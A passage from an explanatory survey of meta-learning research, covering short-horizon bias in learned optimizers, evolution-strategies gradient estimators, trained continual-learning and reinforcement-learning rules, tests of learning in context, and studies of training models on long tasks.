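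They also tuned a learning-rate schedule for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using outer objectives of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The 100-step objective favoured a learning rate that fell much too quickly. After 20,000 steps with that schedule, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher than with the schedule tuned over all 20,000 steps. The error rates differed less, but the network was still badly undertrained.

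Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, so that it optimized its objective well. The failure therefore came from the objective, and optimizing it better would have made the final network worse. In their model, looking one step ahead is good enough either when the gradients have no noise or when the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. In real networks, the noise was hard to remove. When they used a single batch of data for the whole look-ahead, the outer loop set learning rates so large that training became unstable.

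### Estimating the gradient without backpropagation

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the product of Jacobians altogether. The outer loop adds a small random change ε to the mechanism, runs the inner loop, and then runs it again with ε subtracted. If σ² is the variance of the changes, the estimated gradient is the average over many pairs of

ε × [L(ω + ε) − L(ω − ε)] / 2σ²

If a change to ω improves the result, the outer loop moves ω in that direction. This estimates the gradient of a smoothed outer loss, where each value is an average over nearby mechanisms, so narrow cliffs largely disappear. The estimate also stays moderate if the losses do, even when individual derivatives become very large. In 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues found that the variance of the backpropagated gradient started about five orders of magnitude below that of evolution strategies (ES), but rose to about twenty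 orders of magnitude above it as the learned optimizer trained.

ES still needs a complete run for each result, and its noise grows with P, the number of parameters in the mechanism. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) gives the variance from one pair of runs as P + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. By that formula, the outer loop needs to average about P pairs to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

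Truncated ES gives faster updates by scoring one window at a time, but it brings back short-horizon bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduces a method that keeps the short windows without the bias. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) runs many copies of the learner, each of which starts a new window from the state it reached in the last one. Every copy gets a new random change in each window, and PES multiplies the loss in that window by the sum of all the changes the copy has received so far. If a change in the first window raises the loss in the tenth, the gradient estimate therefore includes that effect.

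One test applied PES, in windows of only four steps, to an optimizer that trained a small image classifier for 1,000 steps. PES reached lower losses than truncated ES and gave more consistent results from different starting points. But the sum of random changes it uses gets noisier as the number of windows grows. On a small language-modelling task, the variance fell slightly at first, then rose in proportion to the number of windows.

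ES-Single draws one random change for each copy and keeps it for the whole inner problem. Its variance does not depend on the number of windows. In a test with 5,000 inner steps and ten-step windows, ES-Single did much better than truncated ES, which failed because of bias, and PES, which did poorly because of noise. PES can be slightly less noisy than ES-Single when there are only about 10 to 100 windows.

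| Method | Inner steps before each update | Truncation bias | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | N | No | Memory grows with N and gradients can explode |
| Truncated backpropagation | K | Yes | Ignores effects on later windows |
| Full ES | N | No | Slow updates, and noise grows with P |
| Truncated ES | K | Yes | Ignores effects on later windows, and noise grows with P |
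| PES | K | No | Noise grows with P and usually with the number of windows |
| ES-Single | K | No | Noise grows with P |

Even methods without truncation bias use a slightly outdated gradient if they update the mechanism partway through a run, because the learner's current state depends partly on earlier versions of ω. Smaller updates reduce this error but slow training.

Another approach, forward-mode differentiation, keeps the derivatives exact but calculates them in the other direction. It tracks the effect of each adjustable setting as the inner loop runs, so it does not need to store past states. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared the two directions and found different trade-offs between time and memory. Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*,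 reduced the noise by sharing each setting across many neighbouring steps and averaging their gradients. The averaging adds some bias if the best setting changes over those steps.

One method differentiated through about 10,000 steps of training an image classifier. It matched the best known settings in three hours, while the next best method took 60 hours. But its memory use grows with the number of settings being tuned, and a 12-gigabyte graphics card could hold only about 1,000, which is enough for a schedule of learning rates but far too few for the parameters of a large network.

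### VeLO and training at full length

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google, 2022) used complete training runs in its outer loop, despite the compute they required. VeLO is a learned optimizer in which a recurrent network processes each block of weights and configures a tiny network to update the individual weights in that block. The researchers trained it with ES on a wide range of problems, including image classifiers and small language models. For every gradient estimate, they trained each model to completion and scored only the final loss. The curriculum started with short runs and small models.

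Training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 chip-months. VeLO then trained models faster than Adam on all 83 test problems, even though the researchers tuned Adam's learning rate for each problem and did not tune VeLO. It was more than four times faster on about half of them. All the test problems used small models that one chip could train in under an hour.

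With VeLO, the loss sometimes leveled off or even rose in the middle of a run before reaching a lower value at the end. This is consistent with an outer loop free of short-horizon bias, because any objective that scored only the next few steps would have discouraged it.

However, VeLO needs the total number of training steps before it starts, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. It uses this number to estimate how much of the run remains. This requirement is reasonable for a training run, which has a planned end. An assistant learning a job usually has no planned end, and a mechanism that relied on one might stop exploring too early or too late.

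### Efficient Long-hOrizon learning

Huang and colleagues introduced Efficient Long-hOrizon learning (ELO) in July 2026 and revised it in October. It gets some of the benefit of long runs with very little extra compute. An outer loop usually starts every inner run from a random network, so it keeps repeating early steps that the optimizer already handles well.

ELO saves the learner's state at the point where a run reached its lowest loss, just before progress stopped or the loss began to rise. Most new runs then resume from a saved state, with probability 0.8 in the main experiments. ELO estimates gradients with PES in windows of 50 steps. It saves the accumulated random changes along with the learner's state, so the gradient estimates still include the effect of what the mechanism did before the save on later losses.

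On its own, resuming so often made training unstable, because the optimizer faced difficult late stages before it could make reliable updates. ELO therefore starts by training the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-written one. At first the hand-written optimizer makes all the updates, and the learned optimizer is scored on how closely it matches their direction and size. ELO then gradually hands control to the learned optimizer and replaces the imitation score with the loss on the task, so the learned optimizer can eventually outperform the hand-written one.

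Huang and colleagues applied ELO to two existing designs. The simpler one, small_fc, is a network of about 2,400 parameters that updates each weight separately, and it learned from Adam. The other, Celo2, learned from Muon, a newer hand-written optimizer that adjusts a whole matrix of weights together. Celo2 already contains Muon's central matrix operation.

Both optimizers were trained only on tiny image-recognition problems, optimizing a network with a single layer of 32 units. Training took less than seven hours on one H100 chip. The researchers then used the optimizers on much larger models. In the image tests, these models trained for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The scores below are percentages of images classified correctly.

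| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a common version of Adam | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| small_fc without ELO | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 without ELO | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than the best hand-written ones, and suspect that the four tiny problems used to train them are too few.

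### How far past the training horizon

The inner runs in ELO's training each lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, but a run could continue from where an earlier one stopped, so training could reach much later steps. The furthest step reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with a probability of 0.9. The optimizers worked on language models trained for about 18,000 to 19,000 steps and image models trained for 50,000. Those lengths are 9 to 25 times the longest single inner run, but this ratio can overstate how far the optimizers went beyond their training because it ignores resumed runs.

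At the setting of 0.8, few runs can have reached step 18,000. Each stretch of a run averages about 1,050 steps, so getting there takes around 17 resumptions in a row, which only about 2% of runs would have (0.8¹⁷). ELO is therefore fairly good evidence that a small share of long training can be enough for a small mechanism, but weaker evidence that a mechanism can do without long training.

The optimizers without ELO are a better test of that, since their training runs never went past 2,000 steps. The simpler one did very poorly on the second image model, at 32.1%. Celo2 was trained at the same lengths and still beat AdamW on that model. The obvious difference is the structure people built into Celo2, and for this optimizer that structure helped more on long runs than ELO did.

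People also supplied the learning-rate schedule. Every optimizer in these comparisons used a standard schedule that lowers the learning rate smoothly over the run, and the researchers tried seven starting rates for each. The schedule helps set the size of the steps over time, and Wu and colleagues found that training on short objectives gets those sizes wrong. ELO's optimizers may have learned to handle some of this problem themselves, but the experiments do not show that they would work without the human schedule.

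The choice of resume probability shows that a shorter test can mislead. On a 10,000-step image problem, the lowest setting, 0.1, gave the best result. On the 124-million-parameter language model, which trained for 19,000 steps, higher settings were better. The two tests differ in subject as well as length, so horizon may be only part of the explanation. The researchers chose 0.8 based on the 124-million-parameter model's results, so that model is not a fully independent test of ELO, though the other models are.

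### From an optimizer to an agent learning a job

Short-horizon bias should also affect agents, because it depends on when the outer loop scores the learner. Studying a company's accounts before working through its invoices is like progress along the shallow direction of the valley, in that the benefit comes late. Training on short rollouts will discourage it, whatever method estimates the gradient.

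Exploding Jacobians are less of a concern for an assistant that learns by writing notes. A developer would probably train it with reinforcement learning, which avoids the long product of Jacobians because it does not differentiate through the notes or the company. But when thousands of choices share one score, the gradient estimate is noisy, as it is with ES.

An optimizer also gets far better feedback than an assistant. It gets a new loss at every step, and its outer loop can compare two versions of the optimizer on identical data. In most learned-optimizer experiments, the training data stay the same whatever the optimizer does, whereas an assistant's decisions affect what it sees next, because a client who gets a careless answer may stop writing.

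When a reinforcement-learning agent updates itself, it goes on to collect different data, so a correct outer gradient has to credit earlier behaviour for the later learning it made possible. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in small problems in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*. Leaving out that credit biased the gradient and pushed the outer loop away from a good solution. Including it over a full lifetime of about 80 updates removed the bias, but the variance was several orders of magnitude higher than with the simplest truncated estimate.

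Vuorio and colleagues then tried a grid world in which two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps, and trained a small network to control how much the agent explored. Longer windows led to better solutions, but adding the credit for earlier behaviour made learning very slow. ES learned quickly and then drifted away from the solution it had found. They concluded that none of the methods was good enough to train a complex mechanism on a complicated problem. This may be too pessimistic about current methods, because they tested only a few simple problems and ES-Single came out a year later. Their results are still a reason not to assume that success with optimizers will extend to agents.

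The number of runs ES needs also grows with the number of parameters it trains. Its variance formula implies that a mechanism with 2,400 parameters needs a few thousand pairs of runs for a reasonably clear gradient, and that training all the weights of a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters would take 200 billion pairs. Developers would have to train a much smaller part of the model with ES, or rely on the more detailed gradients that reinforcement learning gets from the model's individual choices.

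ELO's idea of resuming from late, difficult states is probably the most useful one to borrow. A developer could save a simulated company in month five, along with everything the assistant had written, and start many rollouts from there. This would give the assistant much more practice working with a long history of its own. But, as with practice on somebody else's notes, scores from after the save would not teach it what to write down in month one. ELO handles this by saving the accumulated random changes, so that later results still affect its evaluation of earlier behaviour. An agent trained with reinforcement learning would need some equivalent, and the correction Vuorio and colleagues tested for this purpose is what made their gradients so noisy.

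## What trained learning mechanisms have achieved

Despite these difficulties, gradient descent has produced several learning mechanisms that work. A learned optimizer only determines how to update the weights from a gradient it is given. In other experiments, training has determined more of the mechanism, such as how to protect old knowledge or what an agent should learn from a reward.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

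In 2023, Lee, Son and Kim, in *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling*, treated a learner's whole education as one long sequence. Labelled examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on arrive one at a time, from several tasks in turn. After each example, a network updates its internal state:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, yₜ; η)

The weights η stay fixed throughout. After the last example, the network answers test questions from every task, and the outer loss is the sum of −log p(y | x, h_T; η) over those questions. Language models minimise the same loss when they learn to predict the next word, so ordinary training works. The tasks in the final test never appear in training, so the network cannot have memorised them.

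Many earlier methods ran gradient descent in the inner loop. Lee and colleagues avoided the computation needed to differentiate through those steps, which let them use larger networks. On seven benchmarks, they found transformers promising for continual learning, especially with plenty of training data. A standard transformer keeps a record of every example, so its total computation grows with the square of the stream's length. Lee and colleagues also tested versions that compress the past into a fixed-size state, so that computation grows only in proportion to the length.

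At about the same time, *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* applied the same idea to an existing type of network, which changes its own weights as it reads. For each image and label, a weight matrix W produces a key k, a new value v and a learning rate β. Leaving out two standard functions that keep the numbers in range, the update is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + β(v − v̄) ⊗ k

where v̄ is the value the matrix currently gives for that key, and ⊗ turns two lists of numbers into a table of their products. The update moves the stored value toward the new one. People chose this form, but gradient descent trained the starting matrix, which determines the keys, values and learning rates that follow.

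Irie and colleagues trained the network on pairs of tasks, with 75 labelled images for each. The outer loss had three parts: performance on task A just after learning A, on task B after learning both, and on task A after learning both. The third part penalises forgetting. When a network trained without it learned to recognise five handwritten digits and then five kinds of photographed object, its accuracy on the digits was 43.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the third part, accuracy was 81.5%, slightly higher than when the network had learned only the digits.

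Without the penalty, forgetting got worse during training as the network became better at learning. Apparently, it was easier for gradient descent to produce a learner that overwrites what it learned earlier. A developer who trained the company assistant only on how well it learned each new project could get the same result, and would need to ask it about the first project again at the end.

The main comparison with hand-written methods used Split-MNIST, in which a network learns the ten digits two at a time. In the easier version, the network only has to distinguish the two digits in a pair, while in the harder version it has to choose among all ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after five tasks.

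| Method | Within a pair | Among all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 63.2 | 19.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 68.6 | 19.5 |
| GeMCL, which also uses meta-learning | 63.8 | 79.0 |
| Irie and colleagues' learner | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Elastic weight consolidation and Memory Aware Synapses are hand-designed methods that discourage changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. The best hand-designed method in the easier version, Learning without Forgetting, reached 71.0%. The trained learner did better after seeing at most 150 labelled images, though it had already been trained on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The researchers also used spare digit images to select the best version of the trained learner. When they selected it using photographs instead, its accuracy in the easier version fell to about 75%. None of these methods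 could store old examples and replay them, which is a common way to prevent forgetting.

The learner did less well outside the conditions it trained in. One version, trained with five examples of each handwritten character, scored 74.6% on the digits when given five examples of each, but 65.5% when given fifteen. Accuracy was 92.3% on streams of 5 handwriting tasks, 82.0% on streams of 10 and 67.6% on streams of 20. Irie and colleagues also put the learner on top of a large pretrained image model and tested it on shortened, simplified versions of two harder benchmarks. It scored 68.3% and 61.5%, while hand-designed methods using the same kind of pretrained model had scored between 81% and 88% on the full versions.

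The self-modifying part had only two layers, and the longest training run took about a day on one graphics card. A larger learner with more varied practice might do much better, but training on long sequences of tasks is difficult. If the outer loss tests every task so far after each new one, n tasks give n(n + 1)/2 terms, or 15 for five tasks and 5,050 for a hundred. A computer can evaluate many of these terms in parallel, so the length of the sequence is probably the greater problem. Irie and colleagues think ordinary text may already contain something like their objective, in which case large language models would get some of this training from their usual data.

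### A learning rule for games

Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) trained a neural network, DiscoRL, to serve as the rule by which other networks learn. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent's actions and predictions. Gradient descent then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. People wrote this last step, but training determined how the targets are set and what some of the predictions are about. Some of these predictions turned out to track events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards.

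In the outer loop, a large population of agents played different games, all learning by the same rule, and gradient descent adjusted the rule to increase their rewards. The researchers then froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch. They developed one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They developed a second version, Disco103, on all 103 environments in the three collections, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which they had not used to develop either one. DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and it improved when it was developed on more games and a wider variety of them.

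This is the best evidence so far for Clune's 2019 bet. It also weakens the historical part of Byrnes's case, since in 2021 he could not name a major learning algorithm that an automated search had discovered. An agent that starts from random weights in an unfamiliar game cannot be recalling the solution, so the rule must contain something general about how to learn.

The inner loops were long. During the discovery of DiscoRL, an agent's lifetime lasted 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). At normal game speed, 200 million steps would be more than five weeks of continuous play if a step is one frame, or about five months if a step is one decision every four frames. Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps across all its games, and discovering Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

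But the outer loop can use truncation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), DiscoRL's predecessor, slid a window along each agent's updates and adjusted the learning rule to raise the agent's reward at the end of each window.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* why windows are usually short. The outer loop needs second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights change, and computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of updates in the window. Standard software also stores all the intermediate results of each inner gradient calculation. Because the table of second derivatives is symmetric, a program can rearrange the multiplication to avoid storing many of these results. This cut the memory used for them by up to 95% and the running time by up to 25%. DiscoRL used the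 technique, but doubling the window length still roughly doubles the computation.

Suppose a window covers 20 updates and each update brings in 280 new steps of play, the number in Gaspard's smaller experiment. The window then covers 5,600 steps, less than a three-thousandth of DiscoRL's shortest lifetime. As the window slides along, the rule trains on both beginner and expert agents, so it can become good at improving an agent at any stage. But as with any truncated gradient, an early choice gets no direct credit for benefits that appear many windows later.

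*Discovering Temporally-Aware* (2024) tested whether a learned rule could make an agent explore early and settle down later, an ability that depends on such credit. The paper gave the 2020 rule two further inputs, the agent's total lifetime and how much of it remained. Training by differentiating through the agent's updates failed to produce a rule that used this information. Evolution strategies succeeded, and the resulting rules beat every baseline in the comparison.

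### What the game rule does with a long history

Disco103 has its own memory, separate from the agent's weights, that lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) froze this memory, erased it or moved it between agents to see what it does. In a larger version of Catch, a game where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, agents scored 0.97 out of 1 with the memory working normally, 0.95 with it frozen after 400 updates, and 0.79 with it erased after every update.

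Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from what the memory stored early on. Much of that information seems to concern the size of the rewards. With the memory working, agents learned the ordinary version of Catch when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand, but without it they failed when the rewards were small. Adjusting to the size of the rewards is useful, but it is closer to calibration than to accumulating lessons over a long period.

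Luo also reversed the controls partway through Catch. Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, the hand-written deep Q network in Byrnes's Breakout example, but only because the agents stored different amounts of past experience and Disco103's old data disappeared sooner. When Luo gave them equal storage, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied the storage at the moment of the change.

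Disco103 was also not especially good at exploration. In DeepSea, an agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it finds any reward. At a depth of 12 steps, agents using Disco103 solved 12 of 15 runs, about the same as two hand-written methods, which solved 11 each. All three became unreliable at greater depths. Luo's test games are very small and were chosen to isolate one ability at a time, so Disco103 might do relatively better in games more like the ones it trained on.

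Gaspard followed the same discovery procedure with far less computing power, about 616 hours on graphics cards. The training used 16 games generated by random neural networks instead of human-designed games, with lifetimes of up to a million steps. The resulting rule, also called GREMLIN, then trained new agents on six ordinary games for four million steps each. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

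| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule in all six games, even though nobody had designed its training games to resemble them, but it lost to DQN in each one. Disco103 lost to DQN in four, and in Breakout it hardly improved on the untrained rule. The comparison puts Disco103 at a disadvantage, because it was developed with lifetimes at least five times as long and with agents that saw images. Gaspard's agents were much smaller, and in the Atari games they read the console's memory instead of the screen. Even so, a rule that leads on large benchmarks can still do worse than DQN, a method from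 2013, in conditions its training did not cover.

An assistant would meet many such conditions, including colleagues who change in response to it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) paired agents using Disco103 with partners that were also learning, and found that the rule responded slowly to short-run changes in a partner's behaviour. Nothing in the games that produced Disco103 adapted to the agent, so the rule was not trained to account for the effect of an agent's learning on someone else's. It can respond to that effect only indirectly, once it changes what happens in the game.

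### Learning to learn, or learning the answer

Unlike DiscoRL, which changes an agent's weights, other systems keep their weights frozen and learn entirely in context, which makes it harder to tell whether they have learned how to learn. One early method, RL², puts a recurrent network in the same environment for several episodes in a row. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network's internal state carries over between episodes and resets only when the environment changes. The outer loop rewards the network for its results, so the network benefits from using the first episodes to work out which environment it is in.

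Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer by imitation instead of reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the teacher, learns many versions of a task while the researchers record every action it takes from the start of training. The transformer then trains to predict the teacher's next action from a long stretch of that record. If the record up to step t is gₜ, the loss is the sum of −log p(aₜ | gₜ) over all the teacher's actions aₜ. When the researchers freeze the transformer's weights and run it on a task, its scores still rise from one episode to the next, apparently because it learned how to improve with experience by predicting a learner's actions.

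Byrnes thinks there is a more mundane explanation, which is that a successful learner's record also contains good solutions that the transformer can learn directly. If the versions of a task differ only in the location of a reward, for example, the transformer can learn the general solution in training and use its first few episodes to find the reward. Its scores would still rise. Byrnes compares this to a spectator who watches a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, then beats it on the second try. The spectator has learned how to beat that opponent, but not necessarily how to work out an opponent's weakness.

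A commenter offered a later paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, as a counterexample. Its imitators trained on the history of a teacher learning a single task. The researchers disguised the task in many ways by scrambling what the teacher saw and shuffling its actions. One graph showed an imitator far ahead of its teacher after about 30 episodes. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably also trained on the teacher's later, better episodes, which the graph left out. The commenter agreed, because the imitator had learned from a version of the history that skipped ahead, which required a much longer record than the graph showed. The commenter still thought the paper's results on different tasks might be real, but became less confident.

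Byrnes proposed an experiment to determine whether an imitator has learned how to improve or has only learned solutions. The researchers would stop recording well before the teacher mastered the task, train the imitator on that incomplete record, freeze its weights and let it keep playing. Suppose the teacher's best recorded score is 40 and it would have reached 90 if it had continued. An imitator that has only learned solutions should level off near 40, while one that has learned how to improve should keep going and find strategies that appear nowhere in the record.

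A modest gain over 40 would not be enough, because an imitator can beat a clumsy teacher by leaving out its random mistakes. The researchers would need to keep running the real teacher for comparison and check whether the imitator had discovered anything new. In Breakout, for example, they could stop the record before the teacher learned to tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

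None of the experiments that Byrnes and the commenters discussed in detail had stopped the record in this way, and nobody seems to have published a full version in which the teacher keeps running for comparison. Some researchers have trained imitators on artificial histories, which they make by adding noise to a finished agent's moves and then gradually removing it. If the finished agent is mediocre and the imitator ends up much better, that comes close to passing the test, though it would not show how long the improvement could continue.

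The same commenter also pointed to OmniRL, which seems harder to explain as copying. It trained on a huge variety of randomly generated worlds. Each had a set of numbered states, a set of actions, and random rules for which states the actions led to and what rewards they brought. With its weights frozen, OmniRL learned standard test tasks quite unlike its training worlds, and its performance kept improving with experience. It could not have memorised solutions to those tasks, so it had probably learned a fairly general way to find out what each action does and use that information.

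OmniRL did not beat a good conventional algorithm trained separately on each task, and it only works with a limited set of states and actions. In its random worlds, finding out that action 3 leads from state 12 to state 7 makes it easier to plan a route, but does not provide a new idea that helps in understanding the next world. By contrast, learning a company's accounts well enough to explain why its forecasts fail involves several layers of such ideas. OmniRL and DiscoRL are good evidence that training can produce general methods of trial and error, but neither has been tested on this cumulative kind of learning.

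### Language models that know only old texts

Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra requires a model that has not been trained on the subject. Removing a subject from modern text is difficult because traces of it appear in physics, economics and computing. A simpler method is to train a model only on texts from before the subject existed, as developers did with a model called Talkie. The date of the latest texts determines which subjects are new to the model. Mathematicians were using matrices in the 1850s, so a collection that runs into the twentieth century will contain some linear algebra, but nothing about programming in a modern computer language.

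A researcher could put a programming textbook in such a model's context window and ask for programs that the book does not contain. Solving the easiest exercises would show little, because a model can often do so by changing one symbol in a worked example. Harder exercises would require ideas that build on one another. To write a function that calls itself, the model has to understand functions, and before that variables. If it could solve exercises from the tenth chapter only after working through the first nine, and its own notes helped as much as the book's explanations, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction.

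Failure would be harder to interpret. Much less old text survives than modern text, and scanned pages contain errors, so a model like Talkie may be weak for reasons unrelated to the age of its knowledge. The researcher could check by training a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, then comparing how well the two models learn an invented subject. If the modern model did much better, the old model's failure would be at least partly due to weaker general ability. Success could also be misleading, because a reprinted book may have a modern introduction or footnotes that reveal later ideas.

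For now, models like Talkie are more useful for testing Byrnes's prediction than as evidence for or against it. Even a clear success would cover only one textbook in one context window. To study learning over longer periods, researchers would have to teach the model a whole course, with earlier material dropping out of the window, and see whether later subjects became easier.

### The mathematics of late 2026

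AI systems have also produced knowledge that was not in any training data. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) covers the release and the withdrawal of three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

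One group of results concerned the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n numbers. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes algorithms in the October release that need very slightly fewer steps, both for this problem and for multiplying large whole numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026), OpenAI proved on November 24 that the best possible method for the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) steps in the standard model of such calculations. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million.

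In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents working with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They also count against a strict version of the serial-depth argument. To finish a long proof, a model has to state intermediate results and then use them, which it could hardly do if everything it had written were gibberish to it.

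It is less clear whether the systems built new understanding in Byrnes's sense. In early 2026 he thought mathematicians agreed that language models had not come up with useful new ways of framing problems. A proof can settle a famous question by combining known ideas in a way nobody had tried, and the models had learned an enormous number of those ideas in training. Better evidence of new understanding would be a definition or method that first appeared in one of these proofs and that other mathematicians or AI systems then needed for their own work. Byrnes also objected that an earlier system had relied on software to check its proofs, while people did mathematics for centuries without it. That is a fair difference between the two kinds of learner, but it doesn't affect whether the new theorems are true.

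The results are weak evidence about learning over months. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore usually had no chance to learn from one problem before attempting the next. It made some progress on about 9% of them. The release shows how much a model can do in one attempt with what it already knows. This supports Lampinen's point that a model can make discoveries in a field without learning the field as efficiently as a mathematician.

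The two rounds of work on the Fourier transform look more like cumulative progress, because the second went much further than the first in seven weeks. But OpenAI's researchers could have chosen the direction, or trained a better model between the rounds. Pagano's guidance may also have supplied some of the judgement a mathematician builds up over years.

A more direct experiment would give a system a hundred related open problems in sequence and let it keep notes. A second copy of the model would start each problem fresh, with the published literature and the same amount of computation but none of the notes. If the first system gradually outperformed the second by more, and its advantage was greatest on problems that its earlier solutions did not directly answer, it would have learned something about the field by working in it.

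## Whether mechanisms trained on short tasks keep working on long ones

Developers hope to train a system on short tasks, rather than on hundreds of long ones in a row, and find that it still works on long tasks. For the company assistant, this could mean carrying out a job with more steps than any it trained on, remembering in June something it read in January, or getting better at the job throughout those six months. A system can have one of these abilities without the others, just as someone can follow a very long recipe without becoming a better cook.

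*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, argues that the label "long-horizon" hides the differences between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists between sessions. Improvement with experience is a further property, since a system could complete tasks with many steps, attend to long texts and keep information between sessions, yet do its hundredth task no better than its first.

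Counting steps also needs care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, because repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into eighty steps. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the conversation, and one of those sent a message to the wrong person.

### More steps of the same kind

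Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, changed the number of steps in a task while keeping its rules and reasoning the same. In Sudoku, for example, a grid with 40 empty cells has the same rules as one with 10 but takes four times as many moves to fill. They also used Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and a simulated shopping website. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, according to labindex's *horizon length*.

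Increasing task length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes steady improvement on the shorter tasks and sudden collapse on the longer ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment. If a model gets each move right 80% of the time, it completes about 11% of 10-move tasks but 0.1% of 30-move tasks, so almost none of its long attempts earn a reward. If an attempt goes wrong at move 50, training makes all 50 moves less likely, including the 49 good ones.

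*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that the same action can lead to success in one rollout and failure in another, depending on what the agent does afterwards. The resulting noise can grow exponentially with the horizon. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) used Sudoku tasks that need at least 15 turns. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while agents trained with a form of evolution strategies stayed close to the minimum number of turns.

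Kim and colleagues shortened the horizon by letting the model bundle several moves into one action, such as filling three cells at once, or by giving it subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on long tasks. If 30 moves become 10 decisions, and each decision is still right 80% of the time, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 11%. But filling three cells correctly may be harder than filling one, so the gain could be smaller. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) similarly found that long horizons limited how much agents trained on a fixed record of past behaviour gained from more data and compute, and that shortening the horizon helped considerably.

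The models also did well on longer tasks than those they had trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. In one example from WisPaper, a model trained on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve grids with 45.

This is real transfer, but Sudoku makes it fairly easy. After 15 correct moves, a grid with 45 empty cells has 30 left, so it resembles the positions the model trained on. The board also shows everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to remember its earlier moves. And 45 moves is only one and a half times 30. A model that gets 98% of moves right would complete about 55% of 30-move grids and 40% of 45-move grids, even if the extra length caused no new difficulty. According to WisPaper, the models did not transfer well to puzzles that required an unfamiliar solving technique.

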